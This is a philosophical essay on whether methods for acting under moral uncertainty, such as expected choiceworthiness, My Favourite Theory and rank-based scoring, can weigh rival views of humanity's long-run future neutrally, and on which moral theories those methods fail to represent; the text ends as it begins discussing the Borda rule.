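# Whether Methods for Moral Uncertainty Can Choose Fairly Between Rival Views of the Future

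## What these methods do and what neutrality would require of them

A person is morally uncertain when they would still be unsure what they morally ought to do even if they knew every relevant fact. Members of a government considering a carbon tax, for example, might know exactly how much poorer it would make people now alive and how much it would improve the climate for future people, and still not know how to weigh the two groups' interests. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) uses this example to show how ordinary moral uncertainty is. Catholic theologians debated a version of the problem in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and modern philosophers returned to it only in the past few decades. They have since devised methods for choosing what to do based on a person's degrees of belief in rival moral theories.

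People who disagree about the long-run future of humanity might also use a method of this kind to settle their dispute, provided it favours none of the views it combines. Newberry and Ord (2021) state this hope most plainly in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They describe an imagined assembly in which moral theories have delegates, intended as a "value-neutral crucible" for compromise and consensus. They had individual decisions in mind, such as what to order for dinner. Neutrality matters far more in a choice between futures, because that choice may bind people who never shared the beliefs that went into it.

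### Why weigh moral views at all

The most direct way to choose a future is to describe the best one and aim at it, but any such description presupposes a view of the good. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, ask whether the best futures would contain hedonic abundance, austere virtue or something no one has yet thought of, and they accept that reasonable people disagree. The historical record is also discouraging, since most utopias that earlier writers confidently described now look like places people would want to leave.

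Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, tried to avoid the difficulty in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, reconstructs the argument from a thought experiment in which everyone can create worlds by imagining them. A world is stable when none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world in which they would rather live, and a stable world is a utopia for the people in it. People hold different values, and those who share values often weigh them differently, so no single world is likely to be stable for everybody. However, a framework might suit everybody if it provided background institutions within which people form communities, join and leave them freely, and may not force their ideals on outsiders. Nozick identified this framework with the minimal state, which does little beyond protecting people from force and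 fraud. According to the argument, any more extensive state would restrict what communities may be like and so privilege some ideals.

People whose ideal includes ruling others pose a problem for the neutrality of Nozick's framework. Nozick distinguished existentialist communities, which tolerate every other ideal, from missionary ones, which hope to convert everybody by persuasion, and imperialist ones, which are ready to use force. Danaher's *What is Utopia?* (2016) contains the obvious objection that the framework appealed to us because it took no stand on what makes a world best, yet it takes one by shutting out the imperialists. Bader replies that the framework forbids imperialist conduct but not imperialist communities, whose members may live among themselves by whatever principles they like. Everyone can have the community they want for themselves at the same time, but no institution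 could resolve the conflicts between people's preferences about how others live or about which framework should govern all the communities. Bader accepts that, on this reply, every framework imposes its ideals on people who would have preferred a different one.

Nozick's framework is designed to set aside people's wishes about other people's communities. That is a serious drawback for choices about the long-run future, because much of what people want from the future concerns strangers. They may want severe suffering to end everywhere, for example, or as many flourishing lives as possible to exist.

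A more recent proposal leaves the destination open rather than providing for many destinations. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) asks what should follow the arrival of AI far more capable than humans. He recommends aiming for a "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society has good prospects of reaching one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. More exactly, a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where a best feasible outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. MacAskill suggests that such a society would have goods useful for almost any aim, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many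 futures possible and arrange public deliberation so that better arguments win out over time. His list is provisional, and he mentions Nozick's framework as one possible viatopia.

Critics soon pointed out that the waystation itself assumes views of the good. Wei Dai replied to the essay that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society built to let the better ones win needs a standard that some of its members will reject. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. Goldstein and Salib call the proposal "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that it sounds liberal in the abstract but risks becoming illiberal in practice. The list of goods also favors some moral views over others. For example, abundance is worth a great deal on a view that counts every additional happy life, but fairly little on one that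 prizes austerity.

The definition also leaves open which view, or mixture of views, supplies the values, and until that is settled, nobody can say whether a society reaches half of the best feasible value. MacAskill offers variants for people who deny that value comes in quantities and for people who reject impartial value. But a person unsure which of these positions is right would still have to combine them to reach a single verdict on a society, which is a problem of moral uncertainty.

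Goldstein and Salib would rather choose institutions than outcomes, specifically markets under democratic government. Their case for markets relies in part on theorems of welfare economics, and they acknowledge that welfare in those theorems means the satisfaction of preferences, whereas hedonists care about pleasure. So their proposal also favours some views over others. All three proposals replace the choice between futures with a choice between the arrangements that will produce them, and the same disagreement arises there. The remaining option is to start from the views themselves and weigh them openly.

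### From degrees of belief to a choice

The methods use a few common terms. A moral theory, or view, is a set of claims about how options compare morally. It can be a complete system, such as a form of utilitarianism on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. It can also be a position on a single question, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. A credence here is a degree of belief in a moral theory, between 0 and 1. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing an option, according to one theory. Some theories give only a ranking of options, while others also give at least a rough measure of how much better one option is than another.

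MacAskill and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that what a person should do depends partly on how they divide their credence among moral views. One is the case of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she gives some credence to the view that it does. Ordering the risotto is better on the second view and no worse on the first, so there is plainly something wrong with ordering the foie gras.

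The other reason is an analogy with uncertainty about facts, which leads to a definite method. Decision theorists hold that a person unsure of the facts should weigh each possible result by its probability. The same seems right for necessary truths that one has not worked out. If a bet pays a dollar if the thousandth decimal digit of π is 7, ten cents is a fair price, even though the digit could not have been different. Moral and factual doubt can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose Sophie is unsure whether chickens are persons, and cannot say whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what it takes to be a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that one should treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike where the theories' judgments of choiceworthiness are comparable.

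The resulting rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC). For an option A, the expected choiceworthiness is

EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

where C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ, CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to that theory, and the sum runs over every theory in which the person has any credence. The rule is to choose an option for which the sum is highest.

In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) describes an agent who must either lie or put up with trivial social awkwardness. The agent has one third of her credence in Kantian deontology, on which lying violates a fundamental duty, and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, on which the lie does slightly more good than the truth.

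| | Kantian deontology (credence 1/3) | Classical utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | (1/3)(10) + (2/3)(1) = 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | (1/3)(−100) + (2/3)(2) = −32 |

Under MEC she should tell the truth, although she thinks it twice as likely as not that she ought to lie. Baker chose the numbers only for illustration, but the verdict depends on them. The gap between the two options is 110 units on the Kantian theory and 1 unit on the utilitarian one, so truth-telling wins for any Kantian credence above 1/111, a little under one per cent. Dividing the Kantian figures by 110 makes the gap 1 unit on both theories without changing anything the Kantian theory implies about the two options. Lying then wins, because she has more credence in the utilitarian theory. The verdict therefore depends on a rate of exchange between the two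 theories, and philosophers dispute where such a rate could come from. If the rate is steep enough, a theory in which the agent has almost no credence can determine the verdict, a result known as fanaticism.

Another method, My Favourite Theory, is to follow only the theory in which one has most credence. Under My Favourite Option, one chooses whatever is most likely to be permissible, adding together the credences of all the theories that permit it. Variance voting rescales every theory so that its choiceworthiness has the same statistical spread, then applies MEC. A moral parliament models the decision as bargaining and voting among delegates, who are assigned to theories in proportion to credence. Bargaining methods look for an agreement that is better, according to each theory, than the disagreement point, which is the outcome assumed if bargaining fails.

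Newberry and Ord observe that the simpler rules are equivalent to voting systems. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power, My Favourite Option is a form of approval voting, and MEC is a form of range voting, in which voters score the options and the highest total wins. The comparison makes neutrality look harder to achieve, because different voting systems regularly produce different winners from the same electorate, and parties are unlikely to be indifferent between them.

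### Neutrality of effect and neutrality of justification

Political philosophers have long argued about what it would mean for a state to be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, and their distinctions also apply to methods for moral uncertainty. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) sets out the main ones. Under neutrality of effects, a state is not neutral when its policy makes one conception more or less successful, relative to some baseline, and it does nothing to change the success of rival conceptions to the same degree. Under neutrality of justification, a state is not neutral when its fundamental reason for a policy includes a judgment about the value of a particular conception.

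Patten argues that neutrality of effect and neutrality of justification are both inadequate accounts of the neutral state. Neutrality of effect is too strict, because almost nothing a state does is neutral in effect. Legal protection of basic liberties makes dull and unpopular ways of life harder to sustain than they would be if people could not leave them, and a fair distribution of resources disadvantages people with expensive tastes, yet liberals do not think they owe these people compensation. Neutrality of justification is too permissive. Legislators with no opinion on whether any religion is true could satisfy it while establishing the majority's church to strengthen the authority of the state, since they would be favoring that religion without judging its value.

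Both difficulties recur for moral uncertainty. Suppose we must choose between a future of very many modest lives and a future of fewer splendid ones. Whichever future a method selects, some view fares worse than it would have under the other, so requiring that no view ever fare worse would rule out every method that reaches a decision. Neutrality of justification, by contrast, is easy to achieve. The MEC formula refers to no particular theory, and one can defend it by analogy with factual uncertainty without claiming that utilitarianism is better than Kantianism or the reverse. Yet in Baker's example it lets the Kantian theory determine the choice at a credence of one per cent, so a neutral justification can lead to an outcome as lopsided as in the legislators' case.

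Patten's own proposal, neutrality of treatment, concerns what the state provides. A town that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket players equally, even if many people play softball and too few play cricket to make up a game. The nearest counterpart among methods for moral uncertainty is a rule that gives theories equal influence when they have equal credence, regardless of how well the theories then fare.

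A deeper worry is that the reasons for being neutral may not themselves be neutral. John Rawls proposed to derive principles of justice from an "original position" in which people choose without knowing their place in society or their conception of the good. Thomas Nagel objected that this starting point presupposes a liberal, individualist ideal, on which the best thing to wish for is to pursue one's own path unimpeded. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political*, the problem is general, because a principle that rests on values such as equality or autonomy cannot require neutrality about all values. Gaus, in *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, reports that Charles Larmore criticized John Stuart Mill in a similar way. Larmore argued that Mill's principles are neutral between ways of life, but that his argument for them depends on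 the value of individuality, which many people reasonably reject.

Patten accepts the point but tries to show that it doesn't undermine neutrality. He treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, which a state owes its citizens because of a prior commitment that need not itself be neutral. In his case, the commitment is to giving each person a fair opportunity to live by their own conception of the good. This position is coherent and may be the best one available to defenders of the methods. But it gives up the strongest reading of "value-neutral crucible", since people who reject the prior commitment have no reason to use the methods.

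### Four working tests

Neutrality of effect is too strict a requirement, and neutrality of justification is too weak on its own. Four narrower tests are more useful for finding where a method favours one view over another. A method that fails one of them may still be justified.

The entry test requires that a method accept every serious view unaltered. A view is serious if informed people still hold it after considering the objections to it, whether or not it fits a formula easily. MEC works only with numbers, so a theory that only ranks options, or one that forbids an act absolutely, can be included only after somebody has assigned numbers to it, and its adherents may not recognise the result. A defender of MEC could borrow an argument from Patten, who excludes from the scope of neutrality any conception hostile to other people's self-determination and holds that this exclusion follows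 from the value on which neutrality rests. By the same reasoning, a method might exclude views whose adherents refuse to have them weighed against others. Patten is open about the value behind his exclusion, and a defender who copied it would have to be equally open.

Under the equal-say test, theories held with equal credence should have equal influence over the choice. In Baker's example, their influence is far from equal. The agent has a credence of one half in each theory, but telling the truth scores 5.5 and lying scores −49, and the utilitarian theory has almost no effect on the result. Many philosophers would consider this a merit. Newberry and Ord criticize My Favourite Option for ignoring stakes, since a theory on which a decision is grave should intuitively have more influence over it than a theory on which it is trivial. Baker argues that methods that equalize theories by rescaling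 them lose this sensitivity to stakes, and considers the loss unacceptable. The complaint of unfairness is strong where unequal influence comes from an arbitrary choice of unit and much weaker where more really is at stake on one theory than on another, but the main difficulty is telling these cases apart.

The description test requires that a method's verdict not depend on how one divides or describes the theories and options. My Favourite Theory fails it in a case from MacAskill and colleagues. Sophie has 40 per cent credence in a non-consequentialist theory and 60 per cent in utilitarianism, and she can kill one person to save ten. Under this method she should kill, because utilitarianism is her favourite theory. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms, which agree about this case, and gives each of them 30 per cent. The non-consequentialist theory is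 now her favourite, so she should refrain, though nothing relevant to the act has changed.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, answer that two theories count as one if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this makes the problem worse, because real people are almost never certain of that. They imagine Tracy, who has 2 per cent of her credence in utilitarianism and spreads the other 98 per cent evenly over ninety-eight versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The versions agree about the choice in front of her, but under My Favourite Theory she follows utilitarianism, because no version of prioritarianism has more than 1 per cent of her credence. MEC passes this part of the test, because splitting a credence of 60 per cent doesn't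 change the sum if the parts assign the same choiceworthiness. Newberry and Ord warn of a similar problem with options: when one rescales theories over the options at hand, adding a third option can change the verdict on the other two.

The last test is acceptance, which requires that a holder of any view could accept the rule without first giving up the view. Larmore's criticism of Mill suggests this test. The imperialists in Nozick's framework show why it cannot require enthusiasm, only that a person who continues to believe her theory could have reason to abide by the rule. An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows how demanding even this is. Susan, a doctor, can treat a human patient and a chimpanzee, and has equal credence in the view that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and the view that it has significant value. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely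 wrong on the other. The third, splitting the drug between the patients, is slightly wrong on both. MEC favours splitting it, so by following it Susan does something she is certain is wrong.

MacAskill and colleagues defend Susan. They argue that a conscientious person will not do what she believes is wrong instead of something she believes is right, but Susan has no belief about which of the other options is right, so she may choose the small wrong to avoid risking a grave one. This argument is persuasive for one person who is uncertain, but it does not carry over to two people who are each convinced of a different view. Each believes that a fully permissible option was available and would see the compromise as a wrong that the group could have avoided.

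## Moral theories that expected choiceworthiness cannot represent

MEC can take a theory into account only if the theory is expressed in numbers of the right kind. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, objects that this severely limits the method's scope, because many moral views do not assign values to options. How well MEC can include rival theories depends on what it requires of a theory and on which serious views do not meet those requirements.

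### What a theory must supply

MEC can represent a theory only if the theory's ranking of the options is complete and transitive. In a complete ranking, for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal. In a transitive ranking, if A is at least as choiceworthy as B, and B at least as choiceworthy as C, then A is at least as choiceworthy as C. The ordering of real numbers has both properties, so numbers cannot represent a ranking that lacks either. In his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) assumes both properties while developing MEC and discusses incomplete theories only afterwards.

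Expected choiceworthiness also requires the distances between options to have meaning. On an interval scale, the gap between murder and lying might be three times the gap between lying and withholding a trivial truth. If a function CW represents an interval-scale theory, so does kCW + c, for any positive k and any c, because stretching and shifting the numbers doesn't change the ratios between gaps. An ordinal theory allows any transformation that preserves the order, so its numbers carry no information about the size of a gap.

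Distances usually come from a theory's ranking of gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a ranking of gambles fixes an interval scale if it is complete and transitive and satisfies the continuity and independence axioms. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a form of utilitarianism on which saving one person for certain is as good as an even chance of saving two people or nobody. The gap between saving two and saving one therefore equals the gap between saving one and saving none.

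The same procedure can assign a value to a whole future. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill set extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. The value of any other future is the probability p at which getting that future for certain is as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. Suppose someone believes that humanity must never gamble its survival for a better future. She prefers the certain future to the gamble whenever p is below 1, and she prefers the best feasible future when p = 1. No value of p makes the two options equally good, so her view violates continuity and the procedure cannot assign a value to the certain future.

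The numbers must be finite, since an option with some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong has no defined expectation. Finally, the theories need a common unit. Without one, as Carr says in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, averaging their verdicts is like averaging inches with degrees Celsius. Even theories that meet every other condition may lack a common unit, so this problem needs separate treatment.

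### Rankings with missing distances or missing comparisons

MacAskill and colleagues consider Kant's ethics a plausible example of an ordinal theory. On their reading, Kant ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which difference is larger.

MEC cannot use a theory that only ranks options. Suppose that an ordinal theory ranks a self-governing future above one run by benevolent guardians, and both above extinction. A rival theory, held with equal credence, ranks the guardians first. To set aside the problem of units, give each theory's best future the value 1 and extinction the value 0, and suppose that self-government has a value of 0.6 on the rival theory. The expected choiceworthiness of self-government is then 0.8, and that of the guardians is 0.5 + m/2, where m is their value on the ordinal theory. MEC therefore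 favours the guardians if m is above 0.6 and self-government if it is below. The ordinal theory implies only that m is between 0 and 1, so whoever chooses m within that range determines which future MEC favours.

It is unclear how many moral theories are merely ordinal, meaning that they rank options without implying how much better one is than another. Carr imagines a choice among three options: giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school. A merely ordinal theory can rank these correctly, but it cannot imply that giving a dollar less is slightly worse and bombing the school is far worse. Carr finds that absurd and suspects that most credible theories do imply how much better one option is than another, though imprecisely.

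Other theories leave some pairs of options unranked. A person might find a future of great scientific discovery and a future of close religious communities incomparable, and still be undecided after learning that the discoveries would come a year sooner. If she had thought the two futures equally good, that small improvement would have made the first one better. She thinks that neither future is better and that they aren't equal, which can't be represented by giving each future a number, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

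MacAskill and colleagues think that MEC can handle a theory with a few gaps in its ranking of options. One could fill the gaps in every way consistent with the rest of the theory, and call an option better only if it has higher expected choiceworthiness every time. This procedure fails when the gaps are everywhere. In their example, an agent has 99.99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 0.01 per cent in a view on which one person's welfare cannot be weighed against another's, so that an option is better only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. She can save a hundred lives or spare a different person a headache. One way of filling the gaps makes the headache a trillion times as important as the lives, which reverses the result despite the tiny credence. So the agent gets no verdict, although she is almost certain that she should save the lives. The same view would leave nearly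 all long-run futures unranked, because almost any choice between them is worse for somebody. MacAskill and colleagues have to rescale the theories before they can recover the obvious answer.

### Rankings that run in circles or depend on the alternatives

A puzzle made famous by the British philosopher Derek Parfit shows how a person can rank futures in a cycle. Start with a small future of splendid lives. Adding many lives that are modest but worth living seems not to make it worse. A future with the same enlarged population, more total welfare and no inequality seems better than the enlarged one. Yet many people also judge the small future better than this large, equal one, where everybody's life is only fairly good. Anyone who accepts all these judgments, and treats "not worse" as "at least as good", would have to assign the small future a value higher than itself.

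On other views, an option's choiceworthiness depends on what else was available. Founding a settlement where people will have modestly good lives might be permissible if the alternative is that nobody lives there, but wrong if the founders could have given the same people much better lives. MEC can accommodate this in a single decision, because MacAskill defines a theory as a function that takes a decision situation and returns a ranking of its options. But founding the settlement then has no fixed value that carries over from one decision to the next, and adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the verdict on the others.

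### Absolute prohibitions and attitudes to risk

Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) discusses a broad family of views on which some considerations outweigh any quantity of others. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, even if doing so would bring about a future paradise. Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could compensate for the loss of Mozart's music, which implies that a future that keeps the best things in life is better than one that gives them up for any number of mildly pleasant lives.

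These views are clear enough when the facts are certain, but a case from Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) shows how much harder they are to apply under risk. As Tarsney retells it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are heading down a mountain along different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. You accept a theory on which you ought to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but must never kill innocent threats, and you do not know whether either skier realises the danger.

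An absolutist needs to decide what probability of innocence forbids shooting a skier, and Huemer argues that every answer is bad. If any probability above zero is enough, the prohibition covers almost every act, because almost every act has some minute chance of being the forbidden kind. If only certainty is enough, the prohibition almost never applies. Suppose instead that the threshold is 10 per cent, and that each of two skiers independently has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either skier, whatever you do about the other. But you may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17 per cent. Huemer finds the same problem in criminal justice, where a court system that convicts on anything less than certainty will almost inevitably punish some innocent people.

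Plans for the long-run future make this worse. If each generation runs a 1 per cent risk of violating the prohibition, the cumulative risk passes 10 per cent in the eleventh generation. The plan as a whole is then forbidden, even though each generation's part in it is permissible.

Absolutists have replied in several ways. One is to prohibit only intentional harm, on the assumption that people can be certain of their own intentions, but Huemer notes that people may have unconscious intentions, which makes this certainty doubtful. Tarsney derives a threshold from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose that you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but would rather go to a game. Keeping a promise counts as +∞ and breaking one as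 −∞. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If the probability that you promised is one half, painting is certain to reach at least 5, while the game has only an even chance of doing so. The two are equally likely to reach 20, and only painting can reach +∞, so painting dominates. If the probability is 0.49, the game is slightly more likely to reach 20, and painting no longer dominates.

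This gives the absolutist a threshold of one half without using expected values. Tarsney acknowledges that one half looks far too lax for a judge sentencing someone who may be innocent, and treats it as a minimum that other principles could tighten. He holds that shooting each skier is a separate choice, even if a single bullet would hit both. He admits the awkward consequence that you may kill both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately. The reply has drawbacks, but it shows that an absolutist can have a definite rule for risky choices that MEC cannot use.

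A method for choosing a shared future has to take account of more than secular philosophers' views, and many religious people accept absolute prohibitions. Some philosophers think the dispute concerns a view that few people hold. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008), a reply to Jackson and Smith that Tarsney cites, objects that hardly any secular deontologist today is an absolutist.

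A person can also reject expected value without being an absolutist. Under maximin, a gamble is only as good as its worst possible outcome. A certain but mediocre future therefore beats a 99.9999 per cent chance of a wonderful future with a terrible one otherwise. This remains true however good the odds become, short of certainty, so maximin violates continuity. Common-sense morality may violate independence. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people will give up more to turn a 99 per cent chance into a certainty than to turn a 10 per cent chance into an 11 per cent one. MacAskill and colleagues observe that theories designed to fit common sense may therefore not yield an interval scale. One could evaluate risky options by each theory's own rules and enter only the results into MEC, but the distances between those results would then need a basis other than gambles.

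### Optional sacrifices, dilemmas and nihilism

For most purposes, MacAskill and colleagues treat an option as permissible only if no alternative is more choiceworthy. This makes it hard to represent acts beyond the call of duty. Suppose a generation could impoverish itself to improve its descendants' future, and that doing so would be admirable but optional. If the sacrifice and its refusal are equally choiceworthy, even a small credence in another theory can decide between them. If the sacrifice is more choiceworthy, it becomes obligatory.

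MacAskill's thesis leaves out theories on which some acts go beyond duty. In their later book, MacAskill and colleagues argue that most accounts treat these acts as special because they are praiseworthy or serve other people, and that neither feature changes the overall ranking. Some philosophers hold instead that an act is obligatory only when the reasons for it are strong enough. MacAskill and colleagues advise them to count the better act as more choiceworthy even when it is not obligatory, and accept that a separate theory of permissions might then be necessary. Their discussion of charity shows how weak a permission becomes under MEC. They estimate that a person who is 90 per cent sure that giving is optional, and has 10 per cent credence in Peter Singer's view that it is obligatory, should still give $3,200, which was then roughly the cost of saving a child's life.

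MEC leaves out even more of a theory that allows moral dilemmas. On such a theory, a generation that promised its parents to preserve their way of life, and that owes its children freedom from it, may do wrong whatever it chooses. Giving every option a very low value would not capture this, because subtracting the same amount from every option leaves their order and the gaps between them unchanged. MEC would still select the least bad option and class it as permissible.

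Expected choiceworthiness also cannot represent nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. The closest numerical counterpart gives every option the same value, such as zero for both a flourishing civilization and an empty universe. But a nihilist denies that futures stand in any relation of value, including equality. The equal-value function satisfies every formal condition and never affects a decision, even when the agent has 99 per cent credence in nihilism. Many people will think this harmless, because on nihilism nothing is at stake, but a faithful representation of the view would leave every expected value undefined.

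### Views that object to being scored

Some people would object to assigning numbers to their moral beliefs even if somebody found numbers that fit. Makins gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which assign no numerical value to keeping the Sabbath and do not rank acts by how fully they comply. A believer may hold that her descendants must keep the Sabbath wherever they live, because God commanded it and their ancestors entered into a covenant. This is a definite verdict about the future, but it rests on authority and binds particular people, and she may see no sense in asking how much better the future would be if nine tenths of her descendants obeyed rather than eight tenths.

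In another example, which Makins uses to illustrate how MEC works, the method scores a duty based on a relationship. A lottery winner has 60 per cent credence in a view that favours giving the money to close relatives, and 40 per cent in an impartial view that favours a malaria charity. The relatives score 60 and the charity 40 on the family view, and 10 and 1,000 on the impartial view. The expected choiceworthiness of giving to the charity is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, against 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40 for the relatives. Other numbers would give other results, but any numbers would turn an obligation to particular people into extra points for benefits that reach them. Someone who believes she owes her children care because they are hers, not because their welfare counts for more, could fairly object that this misrepresents her view.

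### What a choiceworthiness function represents

Carr calls the missing common unit the "easy problem" of comparing theories, since philosophers have proposed several promising solutions. The "hard problem" is how to include theories that have no precise distances between options. Every choiceworthiness function contains more information than the theory it represents. Even for an interval-scale theory, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but this is harmless within the theory because everybody knows to ignore them. For an ordinal theory, the distances are arbitrary too, and MEC's results depend on them. Scoring the options by rank, as some proposed repairs do, attributes to the theory commitments that its adherents never made. Reducing every theory to a bare ranking discards information that adherents of the other theories consider important.

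Carr proposes to represent a theory by a set of functions and to attribute to the theory only what all the functions share. The set expresses indeterminacy, just as Chile's latitude is best given as a range, from 17 to 56 degrees south. The functions for an ordinal theory share only their ordering of the options, while those for an incomplete theory rank some options differently.

This describes the excluded theories far more accurately, but it is not clear how to combine the sets. Carr considers an agent with equal credence in two theories, each represented by two functions. To calculate an expected value, the agent must pair a function from one theory with a function from the other, and there are two ways to match them. Each way produces two sets of expected values for options A and B.

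| | First matching, one pair | First matching, other pair | Second matching, one pair | Second matching, other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If an option is permissible whenever it is best for at least one pair, then both options are permissible under the first matching, but only A is permissible under the second. Nothing in either theory determines which matching is right. One could use every possible pair, but Carr shows that this misrepresents theories that agree about part of what matters. For truly ordinal theories, the rules that still work forbid little except options that are worse than an alternative in some respect and better in none, so representing these theories faithfully leaves the agent with very little guidance.

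### Translating a theory into numbers

A common reply is that no moral theory is excluded, because one can "consequentialize" any of them. To do this, one counts facts about an act, such as that it is a lie, among its consequences, and then finds a function that gives the highest value to whatever the theory recommends. MacAskill suggests that even people with no conception of a good outcome will need some substitute for one to explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people.

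Translating a moral theory into a choiceworthiness function often preserves its verdicts, at least where the facts are certain and the theory ranks the options without cycles or gaps. For example, a function that gives every lie a value of minus infinity selects the same acts as an absolute prohibition on lying. But the translation does not preserve the theory's reasons. Tarsney observes that a Kantian's reason for avoiding lies is not that they contain an infinite quantity of badness.

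Two translations can match all of a theory's own verdicts and still have opposite effects once MEC combines that theory with another, so matching the verdicts is not enough. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who is almost certain of utilitarianism, has a little credence in an absolute prohibition on lying, and can save ten people by telling a lie. One translation gives saving a life the same value on both theories and makes lying infinitely worse on the absolutist theory, so Doug should not lie. The other gives lying the same disvalue on both theories and makes saving a life infinitely less important on the absolutist theory, so he should lie. Absolutism forbids the lie under either translation. MacAskill and colleagues find the first translation more natural but are not certain of it, and suggest that Doug divide his credence between the two.

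Replacing infinity with a very large number causes a different problem, which Pruss (2022) points out in *Another thought on consequentializing*. Suppose that you should not violate a certain kind of constraint even to save a million lives, and you represent this by making a violation worse than a million deaths. Now suppose you can save ten thousand people only by doing something that you think has a 1 per cent chance of violating such a constraint. One per cent of more than a million is more than ten thousand, so MEC implies that you should let them die, which Pruss considers very implausible. The number gives the right answer when the constraint certainly applies, but it doesn't measure how much weight to give a small chance that the constraint applies.

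The refusal to trade one violation against others is also hard to represent with a choiceworthiness function. Tarsney notes that on deontological theories one should not lie now even to prevent oneself from telling five equally wrong lies later. A function that assigns every lie the same negative value favors lying now. One can correct this by making a lie especially bad from the standpoint of the person telling it, at the time they tell it. But then a future has a different value for each person and each moment of choice, so people deciding on a future together have no single ranking to use for the theory. Tarsney thinks that deontologists who assign finite values and maximize expectations, an approach Seth Lazar has developed, give up most of what made their theories distinctive.

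### Whether the exclusion is principled

In their analysis of good futures, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that are complete and satisfy the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They call completeness "a very substantive assumption" and leave the effect of dropping it to further research. They conclude that most plausible views are "fussy", meaning that few of the futures we might reach are close in value to the best, but this conclusion covers only views that satisfy the axioms. If many futures are incomparable, there may be no fact about how close each comes to the best.

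MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) only when theories have interval scales and a common unit. They say that, for simplicity, they study just a few of the many possible combinations of measurement and comparability.

Some of the conditions can be justified independently of the formula. A cyclical ranking gives no guidance when every option in the cycle is available, and a theory that does not cover risk is of little use for choosing between uncertain futures. A method can reasonably exclude a theory on those grounds, but they do not justify excluding an absolutist who accepts Tarsney's threshold or a person who applies maximin consistently, since both can deal with risk. A defender of MEC could answer that rationality requires continuity and independence, which would make excluding these views principled. But decision theorists dispute that position,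 and MacAskill and colleagues take no side on whether rational agents may be more averse to risk than expected utility theory allows. Without such a defence, MEC excludes these views only because it works by averaging, which requires finite numbers with meaningful distances between them.

But the effects on different moral theories are very unequal. MEC can represent the utilitarian view that one should maximize expected welfare almost as it stands, provided welfare is finite and measurable. Kantian ethics, scriptural commandments and much of common-sense morality must first be translated, and their adherents have good reason to dispute the translation. MEC therefore fails the entry test for these people, although nobody designed it to exclude them.

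## Ways of letting excluded theories in

Philosophers can combine theories with different structures in three broad ways. They can add structure to the poorer theories, remove it from the richer ones, or combine theories of the same kind first and then merge the results. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, finds serious drawbacks in all three and tentatively defends the third as the least bad. Most of the repairs philosophers have proposed add something to a theory that its adherents never included, and the addition sometimes decides the outcome.

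### Scoring options by rank

To handle theories that only rank options, MacAskill borrowed the Borda rule from voting theory. Under each theory, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it. An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the credence in that theory, and the rule selects the option with the highest total.

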